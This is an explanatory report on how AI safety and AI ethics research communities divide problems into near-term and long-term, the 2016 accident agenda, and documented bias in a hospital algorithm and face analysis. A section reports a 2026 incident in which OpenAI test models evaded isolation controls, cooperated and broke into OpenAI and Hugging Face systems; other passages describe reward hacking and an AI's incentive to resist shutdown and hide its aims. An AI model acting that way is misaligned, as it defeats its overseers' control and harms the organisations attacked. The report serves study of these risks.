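# Near-term and long-term priorities in AI safety research, and the place of harm to consumers

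## What research agendas are and who disagrees about them

A research agenda is a published list of problems that a group of researchers thinks others should work on, with reasons. The best-known agendas in artificial intelligence (AI) set out what researchers would have to solve before people could trust AI systems. Their authors and critics disagree about what to include, especially how much attention to give to harm that AI already does and how much to disasters that more capable systems might cause.

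Hospitals have used a model that referred too few Black patients for further care. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists this among the well-documented harms of AI. A bank's model could refuse people credit in much the same way. Some years from now, a company could also build a system more capable than its own engineers, find it pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it, and be unable to switch it off. People disagree about which of these problems safety researchers should work on, partly because they disagree about what "safety" means. Anyone who writes a research agenda has to choose a definition, at least for those who follow the agenda.

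### What an agenda can influence

In a 2016 interview (Conn, *Transcript*), Dario Amodei describes how one research agenda came about. He had recently moved from Google to OpenAI and, with several colleagues, had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda about accidents in machine learning systems. Amodei had looked for earlier work on how such systems fail and found it scattered across largely unrelated literatures, much of it tied to particular applications. He wanted to review that work in one place and set out what remained to be done.

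Amodei also reported that Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly doubted long-term worries about AI, praised the paper. Amodei thought much of such doubt had come from vagueness, because nobody could see how to work on the problem. The paper put it in a form where a researcher "can actually sit down and write a paper on it". An agenda can turn a worry into a task that a doctoral student can choose and a funder can judge, even though it commands no money or staff. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace several later lines of work back to the 2016 list, including methods for constraining harmful behaviour and for inspecting the inner workings of models. It is hard to tell from the order of events how much of that work researchers would have done anyway.

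Silva and Oduro argue that what counts as safety also affects testing and funding. Leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Most of these frameworks have thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control over a system. Most have no threshold for a model that works worse for one racial group, although Silva and Oduro note that NVIDIA and Cohere do cover discrimination. They argue that the frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests then affect which research can get funded and published. The first step is plausible, since a threshold creates demand for a test. Silva and Oduro assert the second step more than they demonstrate it, because their study measures what researchers publish and cannot show why.

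### Alignment, existential risk and extreme risk

Much of the argument uses three terms. Alignment is the effort to ensure that AI systems behave as humans intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) describes the original focus of AI safety in roughly this way. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Extreme risk is broader and covers any risk of catastrophic harm. An epidemic that killed many millions of people would be extreme but not existential if humanity recovered.

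Many safety researchers think that failures of alignment could lead to an existential catastrophe. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) summarizes the reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He first claims that machines could be far better than humans at the kinds of thinking relevant to taking over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, and it would be odd if that search had found the best possible design. He then argues that such machines may arrive in the not-too-distant future, and that unless their makers take great care, the machines may end up with goals quite different from human ones.

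The worry about the off switch is that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running, because it could do less for that goal if someone turned it off. It might also have a reason to conceal its aims until it was strong enough to resist. Häggström concedes that nobody has proven the claim about goals and that the timing is very uncertain. He concludes that the case is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish, which is a weaker claim than that disaster is likely.

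### Two research communities

Researchers in this area fall loosely into two communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended or catastrophic harm. AI ethics is research on how AI systems affect people and groups, including fairness, privacy and accountability. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts similar labels "for the sake of convenience" and notes that alignment is sometimes treated as a third community and sometimes as part of either of the other two.

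Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear behind AI safety to a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener warned that more efficient machines would bring domination by machines closer. A community formed around such ideas in the early 2000s. Its best-known writers were Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Neither came from machine learning. According to Roytburg and Miller, the 2016 agenda turned these philosophical concerns into a technical programme.

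AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. Researchers found discrimination in face analysis, health care and search engines, and the field grew as companies deployed more systems and the harms became visible. It draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, among other sources. Bo and colleagues trace AI ethics and AI safety to some common origins, including the older discipline of safety engineering.

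The questions each community asks show how their everyday work differs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of papers from both. Ethics authors were almost the only ones to write about people who cannot contest an automated decision, companies that collect data without consent, and software that manages employees. It was mainly safety authors who wrote about tampering with the reward signal that trains an agent, collusion between agents, and language models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Both groups worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, and weak governance.

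Methods differ too. Safety researchers mostly run experiments on models, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Ethics researchers also build metrics, but they have a stronger tradition of interviews, audits and work with the communities that a system affects. Bo and colleagues point out that in a common training method, human raters provide training data by choosing which of a model's answers they prefer, but nobody studies how the model affects the raters.

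Roytburg and Miller describe alignment as a problem of control for one community and of justice for the other. In the hospital case, a researcher who thinks in terms of control would look for where the model's goal or data departed from what the designers wanted. One who thinks in terms of justice would also ask whose wishes the design reflected and whether the hospital's history had made its records unfair. A researcher can pursue both lines of inquiry, and Roytburg and Miller regard them as complementary.

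The communities also publish in different places. Ethics has two main conferences, on AI, Ethics, and Society and on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, both with proceedings since 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they had to collect safety papers largely from the output of laboratories and individual researchers. Safety work appears at general machine learning conferences, as preprints, and on web forums such as LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes an intellectual community that researchers built outside the universities, and suggests that in escaping academia's problems they may have lost some of its strengths. At least one organization, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, deliberately brings the two communities together, and its annual conference draws people from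 both.

A broad definition of AI safety would remove much of this border. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. A study of the hospital's model would then count as safety research. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that this definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. Silva and Oduro, who had to sort papers into safety and ethics, chose a much narrower definition of safety centred on highly capable systems and catastrophe, and they acknowledge that such definitions are a design choice.

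### Effective altruism, donors and the critics

Money and ideas for AI safety have come largely from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how they can do the most good, and from its offshoot longtermism. Longtermists hold that a vast number of people may live in the future, so the value of what we do now depends greatly on how it affects them. They therefore give very high priority to preventing human extinction, which would rule out all of those future lives.

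The most detailed study of this field is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They treat the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, meets the arguments about existential risk there and on the forums, chooses a career accordingly, and goes to work at a company that builds large language models. By then the same community has informed the student's major decisions and, increasingly, the views of journalists and policymakers.

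In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, and many of its grants strengthened the community and extended its influence. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community carried on after his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. They chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their work does not show whether that field depends on a donor network of its own.

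A close network with common funders can repeat its own mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes from the study a warning about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on personal trust, and proposes rules that would open the community's claims to outside checking. But an account of how a belief spread does not show whether the belief is true. Ahmed and colleagues describe their aim more modestly, as understanding a culture in order to evaluate its claims.

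Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a stronger accusation. Gebru, a computer scientist who once worked at Google, leads the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which, according to TIME, studies the poorly paid workers on whom the AI industry depends and the ideologies of the people at its top. In a 2024 paper, which has a companion page from DAIR called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres ask how artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities that match or exceed human ones, became a leading goal of the industry. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they trace the group's ideas about intelligence and human improvement back to eugenics. They also see a religious pattern in the group's hopes for paradise and fears of apocalypse, and they argue that it spurs believers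 to build the dangerous machine first. Silva and Oduro take up this history and conclude that AI safety neglects racism because of the field's roots.

Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, replies with some heat. He calls the search for eugenic ancestors "grievance archaeology" and complains that Gebru and Torres cut the end of a sentence by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said he thought digital intelligence overtaking humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that "bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Silva and Oduro print the same shortened version. Without the ending, Hinton can seem to dismiss bias and discrimination, when he was ranking them as the less serious threat.

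Häggström grants Torres that the heads of the leading AI companies sign statements about the danger and then race ahead, which is about what one would expect if concern for safety and enthusiasm for building AI were as closely related as Torres believes. He also accepts that many safety researchers came to the field through effective altruism, and that he has used longtermist arguments himself. But he now thinks these arguments are a roundabout way to make the case, because he fears that AI may kill people alive today, within years, and one doesn't need a theory about distant generations to worry about that.

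### The pressure in 2016

In the 2016 interview, Amodei said his motives began with ordinary failures. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms did terribly on accented or noisy speech. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study problems he could test on existing systems, hoping the results would help people understand more extreme scenarios later. He called his difference with people worried about superintelligence "more tactical".

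That emphasis suited a time when people had to justify long-term concerns more than short-term ones. Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that tries to steer technology away from extreme risks, had watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer. She recalled speaker after speaker insisting that the talks should deal only with short-term issues and that nobody needed to address advanced AI yet. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had famously compared worrying about the long term to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yet Conn noticed that when the speakers discussed their own research, they kept raising control, transparency and bias, which she thought would matter for advanced systems as well. She had a side in the argument, and this is her recollection, not a record of the sessions. However, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic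 Risk Institute, who had attended one of the symposia and joined the interview, said he had met the same focus on short-term questions there and in many other conversations.

Baum suspected that indifference was a bigger obstacle than opposition. He remembered engineers who listened to him talk about the social effects of their work and then told him to get back to it. Amodei was less worried about indifference. He said that some of his colleagues cared most about fairness or jobs, and that he had never met anyone who thought only one of these problems deserved attention. He did not mind if much of the field ignored them all, as long as enough researchers worked on them. Until about a year earlier, he had thought too few did.

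## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People who argue about priorities in AI research usually sort problems by date. They call invasions of privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars near-term issues, and they call machines that can outthink humans a long-term one. A 2015 research agenda already had separate short-term and long-term lists. But people who use these labels often mean different things by them.

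Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared earlier writers' definitions. Miles Brundage, for example, in his 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Some problems fit neither definition, because the first depends on when people face a problem and the second on what the technology can do. For example, software already in use might slowly change what people expect to keep private, with nobody minding until 2045. Society isn't grappling with that today, and the problem doesn't require better AI.

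Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that each label stands for several features that often go together. A typical near-term issue comes from existing systems, affects people now and is fairly well understood. A typical long-term issue comes from much more advanced systems, lies far in the future, and could be severe and have very lasting consequences. They asked researchers to say which of these features they mean.

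### When the capability arrives and how long the harm lasts

Researchers can choose between studying the AI that exists and studying AI that is much more advanced. They can also choose between effects on society now and effects far into the future. Prunkl and Whittlestone treated these as separate choices and plotted issues on a chart with one axis for each. A simplified version of the chart has four cells:

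| | Harm that comes soon and ends | Harm that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI that exists now** | A biased lending model | Surveillance that entrenches a government |
| **More capable AI, later** | A new agent that does damage in its first week | A loss of control that nobody can reverse |

The lending model is a typical example of what people call near-term harm. Engineers already know how to build it, it turns applicants away as soon as a bank starts using it, and the bank can correct it. An irreversible loss of control is the usual long-term example, because it would take a system more capable than today's and nobody could undo the result. The labels work well enough for problems like these two, but some problems fit neither example.

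Surveillance is harder to label. Cameras, face recognition and software that scans messages in bulk already exist. A government that used them to find the organisers of every protest might become impossible to remove, and people not yet born would live under it. Researchers who sort problems by capability would call this near-term, while those who sort by impact would call it long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers neglect such problems because the problems don't clearly belong to either camp. Their examples were injustices from today's algorithms that turn into permanent inequality, and changing norms about personal data. The University of Cambridge essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* adds that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality.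 Some writers go further and describe accumulative existential risk, in which ordinary harms build up until society collapses.

Prunkl and Whittlestone set no minimum duration for "lasting". Forty years of unfair lending would be a lasting injustice by the standards of social policy. A longtermist may have centuries or more in mind, and would want to know what could keep an injustice going for that long. In the surveillance case, the government could use the same tools against anyone who tried to remove it. It is less obvious what would preserve a lending model's bias for so long, since banks replace their software and voters can change the law.

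The remaining cell has the opposite combination, a future capability and damage that happens quickly and is repaired. Suppose that some years from now a company releases an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) far more capable than any before it. Within a week the agent wipes the records of several hospitals, and staff restore them from backups by the end of the month. This case may seem too speculative to study to someone who works on present systems, and too small to someone who worries about extinction.

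Prunkl and Whittlestone also placed research groups on their chart. They put the AI Now Institute in the corner for present systems and immediate effects, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, among the groups that study the lasting effects of both current and advanced systems. They placed most of their own research with the medium- and long-term effects of present and moderately advanced AI, because they thought others had neglected that area. Researchers often think their own subject is neglected, so this is weak evidence about how much work there was. But neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes the area well.

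Both scales are also continuous. AI could improve in many ways before it comes close to superintelligence, and its effects can begin next week, in eight years or in eighty. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the next five to ten years deserved separate attention, and the Cambridge essay makes a similar case for the next five to fifteen. According to the essay, work on near-term issues tends to follow scandals, such as the discovery of racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole. Work on human-level AI requires such broad assumptions that it is difficult to say what anyone should do about it now. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are plain it is often too late to change them. Effects five to fifteen years away might be close enough to predict and still possible to change.

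Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, writes about what lies between "near-term" and "long-term". But "medium-term" is as ambiguous as the other two labels unless its users say whether it refers to AI systems or to their effects on people.

### Certainty, severity and the beliefs behind them

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the labels also cover two differences unrelated to time. Researchers differ over how certain a harm must be before they will work on it, and over how much priority to give extremely large harms. Andrew Ng, in his remark about overpopulation on Mars, doubted that anyone could work productively on something so uncertain. The donor Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that, all else equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply.

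These preferences conflict. The harms people understand best are mostly ones that have already happened, and human extinction cannot be one of those. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the split between the two communities. But extreme harm could also come soon. If someone used an existing model to help start an epidemic next year, the harm would be extreme, and it would be near-term by any definition based on dates.

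Moral beliefs underlie these preferences. Some people think we owe more to those alive now than to those who may live later, and some think we should help the worst off first. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect people who prioritise the worst off to choose work on fairness, whatever they think about uncertain risks. That probably describes how people behave, but Baum (2018) points out in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that egalitarian principles can also lead towards the far future. If all lives have equal value, future lives arguably do too, and there could be vastly more of them. Baum finds it ironic that the principle behind opposition to racial bias can also lead someone to set racial bias aside. To reach that conclusion, a person must also believe that actions taken now can make a large difference to those future lives, which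 is a question of fact.

Many of the other disagreements are also factual. People differ over how fast AI will improve, how much damage a loss of privacy or a rogue system would do, and whether research done today can help. A 2016 exchange shows how easily debate over dates can distract from these other questions. Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not a threat to humanity because experts in a survey did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, had never claimed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk at that time, which a better survey could not have settled.

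Researchers can also share the same label for quite different reasons. One may study today's lending models because she thinks advanced AI is a century away. Her colleague may expect it within ten years and still believe that his first priority should be helping people who are unfairly denied loans. New evidence of fast progress might change her plans but not his.

### Other ways to divide the field

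Some critics of the division don't want to replace the labels. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) accept that there are two sets of issues and two apparent communities, but object to the belief that they are unrelated. They argue that people who care about the distant future should follow present debates, because the research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now could affect what happens later. People who care about present harms, they add, could use their colleagues' forecasts and contingency plans.

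This argument is about consequences and does not change the priorities themselves. Someone can want banks to lend fairly without believing that fair lending will help control a superintelligence. A long-termist who accepts the argument has a reason to care about today's lending rules, but only to the extent that they influence later ones.

Baum goes further, dividing AI experts into presentists, who say attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists, who say it should go to AI that might transform the world. He dates the presentist camp to the slump that followed the field's failed early predictions of human-level machines, when most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems. People in each camp have different motives. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence because it would be a grand scientific achievement, while others worry about the fate of future generations.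 Many presentists prefer work they can test, some fear that talking about superintelligence would hurt their reputations, and others object to what AI is doing to people now.

Baum would rather separate those who develop AI for its effects on society, whom he calls societalists, from those who develop it for its own sake, whom he calls intellectualists. The engineers who had dismissed his talk of social effects were more or less intellectualists. This division puts Kate Crawford, who had written in *The New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from sexism and racism in algorithms, on the same side as Bostrom. Baum rewrites a passage of her article so that its target is scientific triumphalism.

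Baum hopes that a habit of caring about social effects would survive changes in technology. "What is now long-term AI may one day become near-term AI", he writes, and researchers who had learned to care about the effects of today's systems would then care about the effects of later ones. He supports this mostly by analogy with norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted once people adopted them. His definition of a societalist also covers some unexpected people, such as an engineer who builds the most powerful system she can, as fast as she can, because she expects it to cure diseases. Two societalists with one grant to award would still have to choose between work on a biased hospital model and work on a possible loss of control. Baum accepts this and regards such disputes as ordinary ethics and politics.

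In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to almost all of these terms. They write that "near term" is inaccurate, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that it can suggest that people who work on these problems are short-sighted. They say "long term" flatters people who describe themselves that way and is probably inaccurate too, since failures to control AI might do serious harm within a decade, "if not already".

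Bristow and colleagues also object to the names of the communities. Reserving "ethics" for one side is misleading, they argue, because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction implies that a biased policing system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it singles out. "Alignment" can be a euphemism, as when someone calls an unfair decision about a person's job or credit a misalignment. Bristow and colleagues still need names for the two stereotypes, so they settle for "Ethics" and "Alignment", both capitalized.

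They also suggest that the real disagreement between the sides is over how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. Researchers on the alignment side mostly think this will be possible eventually if the technology keeps developing. Those on the ethics side think it very unlikely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future. That difference affects, among other things, how urgent the problem seems and how much money it deserves. This account is more useful than the labels because evidence could change somebody's mind about a probability.

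The literature gives the old distinction some support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers covered AI's current and near-term effects on working conditions and the environment much more, and that only safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. But safety papers were also the only ones to use the terms for technical bugs and for backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. Engineers can find these faults in models that exist today. "Long-term" may therefore describe why many safety researchers chose their field better than it describes their daily work.

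### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, something that people had long considered a "long-term" concern happened while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several of its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI used only internally, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July.

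A classic long-term worry is that AI systems might cooperate to escape their developers' control and act against the purpose of their task. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, wrote a 91-page analysis focused on how OpenAI's agents had worked together.

In 2020, a reader of Prunkl and Whittlestone would have put an event like this in the cell for a future agent that does quick damage. By the end of July 2026, it belonged in the same cell as the biased lending model. Only the timing of the problem had changed. Anyone who had put off work on uncontrolled agents because the problem was long-term would have had about six years to do it.

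The incident is much weaker evidence about extreme outcomes such as an irreversible loss of control, because OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and investigators could study it afterwards. A sceptic could add that the fault lay in poor containment, since OpenAI had set its models to work on cyberattacks and had lowered their safeguards. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier.

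Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI also had chances to step in, but missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so what outsiders know about the earlier weeks comes largely from OpenAI itself. Even on the most charitable reading, OpenAI was running models that it could not contain, a situation that many people in 2016 thought too remote to discuss.

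### How the terms apply from here on

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In June, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* had put artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If the shorter timeline is right, some problems that people call long-term will arrive before the next American presidential election, and the label no longer indicates how long there is to prepare.

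The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are too common in the literature to drop. In this report, a near-term issue is a problem that AI already causes or is about to cause. A long-term issue is a problem that people expect from more capable AI, or one whose effects would last very long. Some problems are both, such as surveillance that entrenches a government. Neither term implies how likely a harm is or how many people it would affect, and an extreme risk may be two years away or fifty.

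## What counts as an accident, and whether discrimination is one

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts problems by cause rather than by date. It covers only accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design an AI system badly. In an accident, the designers have a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system they build for it does harm they did not expect. For example, there may have been an accident if a hospital sets out to find its sickest patients and its software instead finds those whose care costs the most. A burglar's model that opens locks is not an accident if he trained it to do that, because he intended the result.

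"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately leaves some subjects out. The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" before turning to "another class of problem". Near the end, they listed six related subjects: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Under fairness, they included the question of how to ensure that machine learning systems don't discriminate. They thought research on these subjects was urgent and promising, and that many of them were closely related to accidents or overlapped with them, but they did not work out how large the overlap was.

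Much of the public discussion of accidents had been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to speculation that lacked precision. They regarded small accidents as a concrete threat once machine learning controlled factories or health services, and found the risk of larger ones harder to gauge. They hoped their work would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Focusing on accidents is therefore not the same as focusing on the long term. One of their examples, a speech recogniser that fails on noisy recordings and is confident in its mistakes, was a near-term issue when they wrote.

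### Three sources of failure and five problems

The agenda traces accidents to three sources. The first is a wrong objective. Training pushes a system to maximise an objective function, which is a formal measure of success, and if that measure differs from what the designers wanted, even a perfect learner with unlimited data will do harm. The second is an objective that the designers can't check often enough. They can recognise good behaviour when they examine it, but the system has to extrapolate from the few judgements they make. The third is faulty learning, where the objective is right but the data are too few or badly chosen, or the model is too simple to learn what it should.

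Amodei and colleagues divided these sources into five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. In the first, *negative side effects*, a robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase because nothing in its objective concerns vases. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they could not list everything in an office that a robot might damage. Penalising any change to the surroundings instead would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing things too. A better version would compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy.

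In *reward hacking*, the robot scores well without doing the job. If it gets a reward whenever it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera, and if it gets one for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that robots that clean well use a lot of bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target.

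*Scalable oversight* deals with objectives that are too time-consuming to check often. A cleaning robot in an office should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone. The most reliable test is to ask everyone in the office whether they have lost anything, but nobody will answer that for every object on the floor. The robot has to learn from a few such answers and from signs that are easier to observe. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a simple experiment, which is to hide the reward in 90 percent of training episodes and measure whether a system still learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward.

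The remaining two problems come from learning itself. The first is *safe exploration*. A robot that learns by trying things might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can let it experiment in a simulation, or limit its experiments to situations where they could recover from its worst mistake. The second is *distributional shift*, in which the system meets conditions that differ from those in its training. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office dog with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well in new conditions, or else to detect that it could not and act cautiously or ask for help.

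"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that the risk of accidents will matter more as AI systems become more autonomous. It says that systems which only make recommendations to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". Much of the discrimination that researchers have since documented comes from such systems.

The best-documented cases below involve systems that hospitals, technology companies and courts were using between 2013 and 2017, before large language models. Their figures cannot show how current models treat job applicants, borrowers or patients. But the cases are detailed enough to show what kind of failure each one was and whether the 2016 definition applies.

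### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools assessed about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. Unlike most outside auditors, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with records of what later happened to the patients.

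The sample consisted of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. Black patients were more ill than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

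To estimate the effect on admission, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would identify automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used each patient's actual health that year, which a real algorithm would have to predict, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

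The fault lay in what the algorithm predicted. Its makers had trained it on insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, using cost to measure health made patients who received less care appear healthier.

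This is a misspecified objective in the sense of the 2016 agenda. The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict cost. It already did that well, so better learning would not have helped. Amodei and colleagues had described objectives that do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Obermeyer and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their case, writing that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

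This failure is simpler than the one with the bleach. Using bleach was a fair sign of good cleaning until the robot began to aim for it. Cost was already a worse measure of need for Black patients before anyone built a model on it, and the algorithm could not game the measure. An auditor could have found the problem by comparing patients' costs with their illnesses in the hospital's records.

Obermeyer and colleagues complicate the question by calling the choice of cost "reasonable". The programme was partly meant to save money, and other developers, commercial and academic, also predicted cost. If a hospital had only wanted to find its most expensive patients, the algorithm would have worked as intended. But Obermeyer and colleagues also say that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, so cost was not the only sensible target, nor clearly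 the best. I think the stated aim is the right test, but outsiders usually have only the designers' word for what they intended.

The remedy also fits the agenda. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. With the new target, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

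The algorithm did not use race. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus call this approach "fairness through unawareness" in a 2020 *Nature* article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Kusner and Loftus point out that it often fails because other data reflect past discrimination, as the costs did here.

The case is also evidence against the view that recommendations are fairly harmless. For most of the patients it flagged, the software only advised a doctor, who could look at the records and disagree. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked as many patients from each score band as joined, but at random, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band, the figure would have been 26.9 percent. Doctors corrected very little of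 the bias, which is relevant to Raji and Dobbe's later criticism that the agenda neglected the people and organisations around a model.

### Face analysis that failed on darker-skinned women

Face analysis seems to be the reverse of the hospital case, where the objective was wrong but the learning was good. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classified a photographed face as male or female. They suspected that existing test sets would hide failures on some groups. In one released by the US government, about 80 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. So they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist rated each person's skin on a standard six-point scale.

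They ran the test in April and May 2017. Error rates, in percent, were as follows:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| **Face++** | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| **IBM** | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent, high enough that a company could have advertised it. But darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the sample and more than 60 percent of each product's errors.

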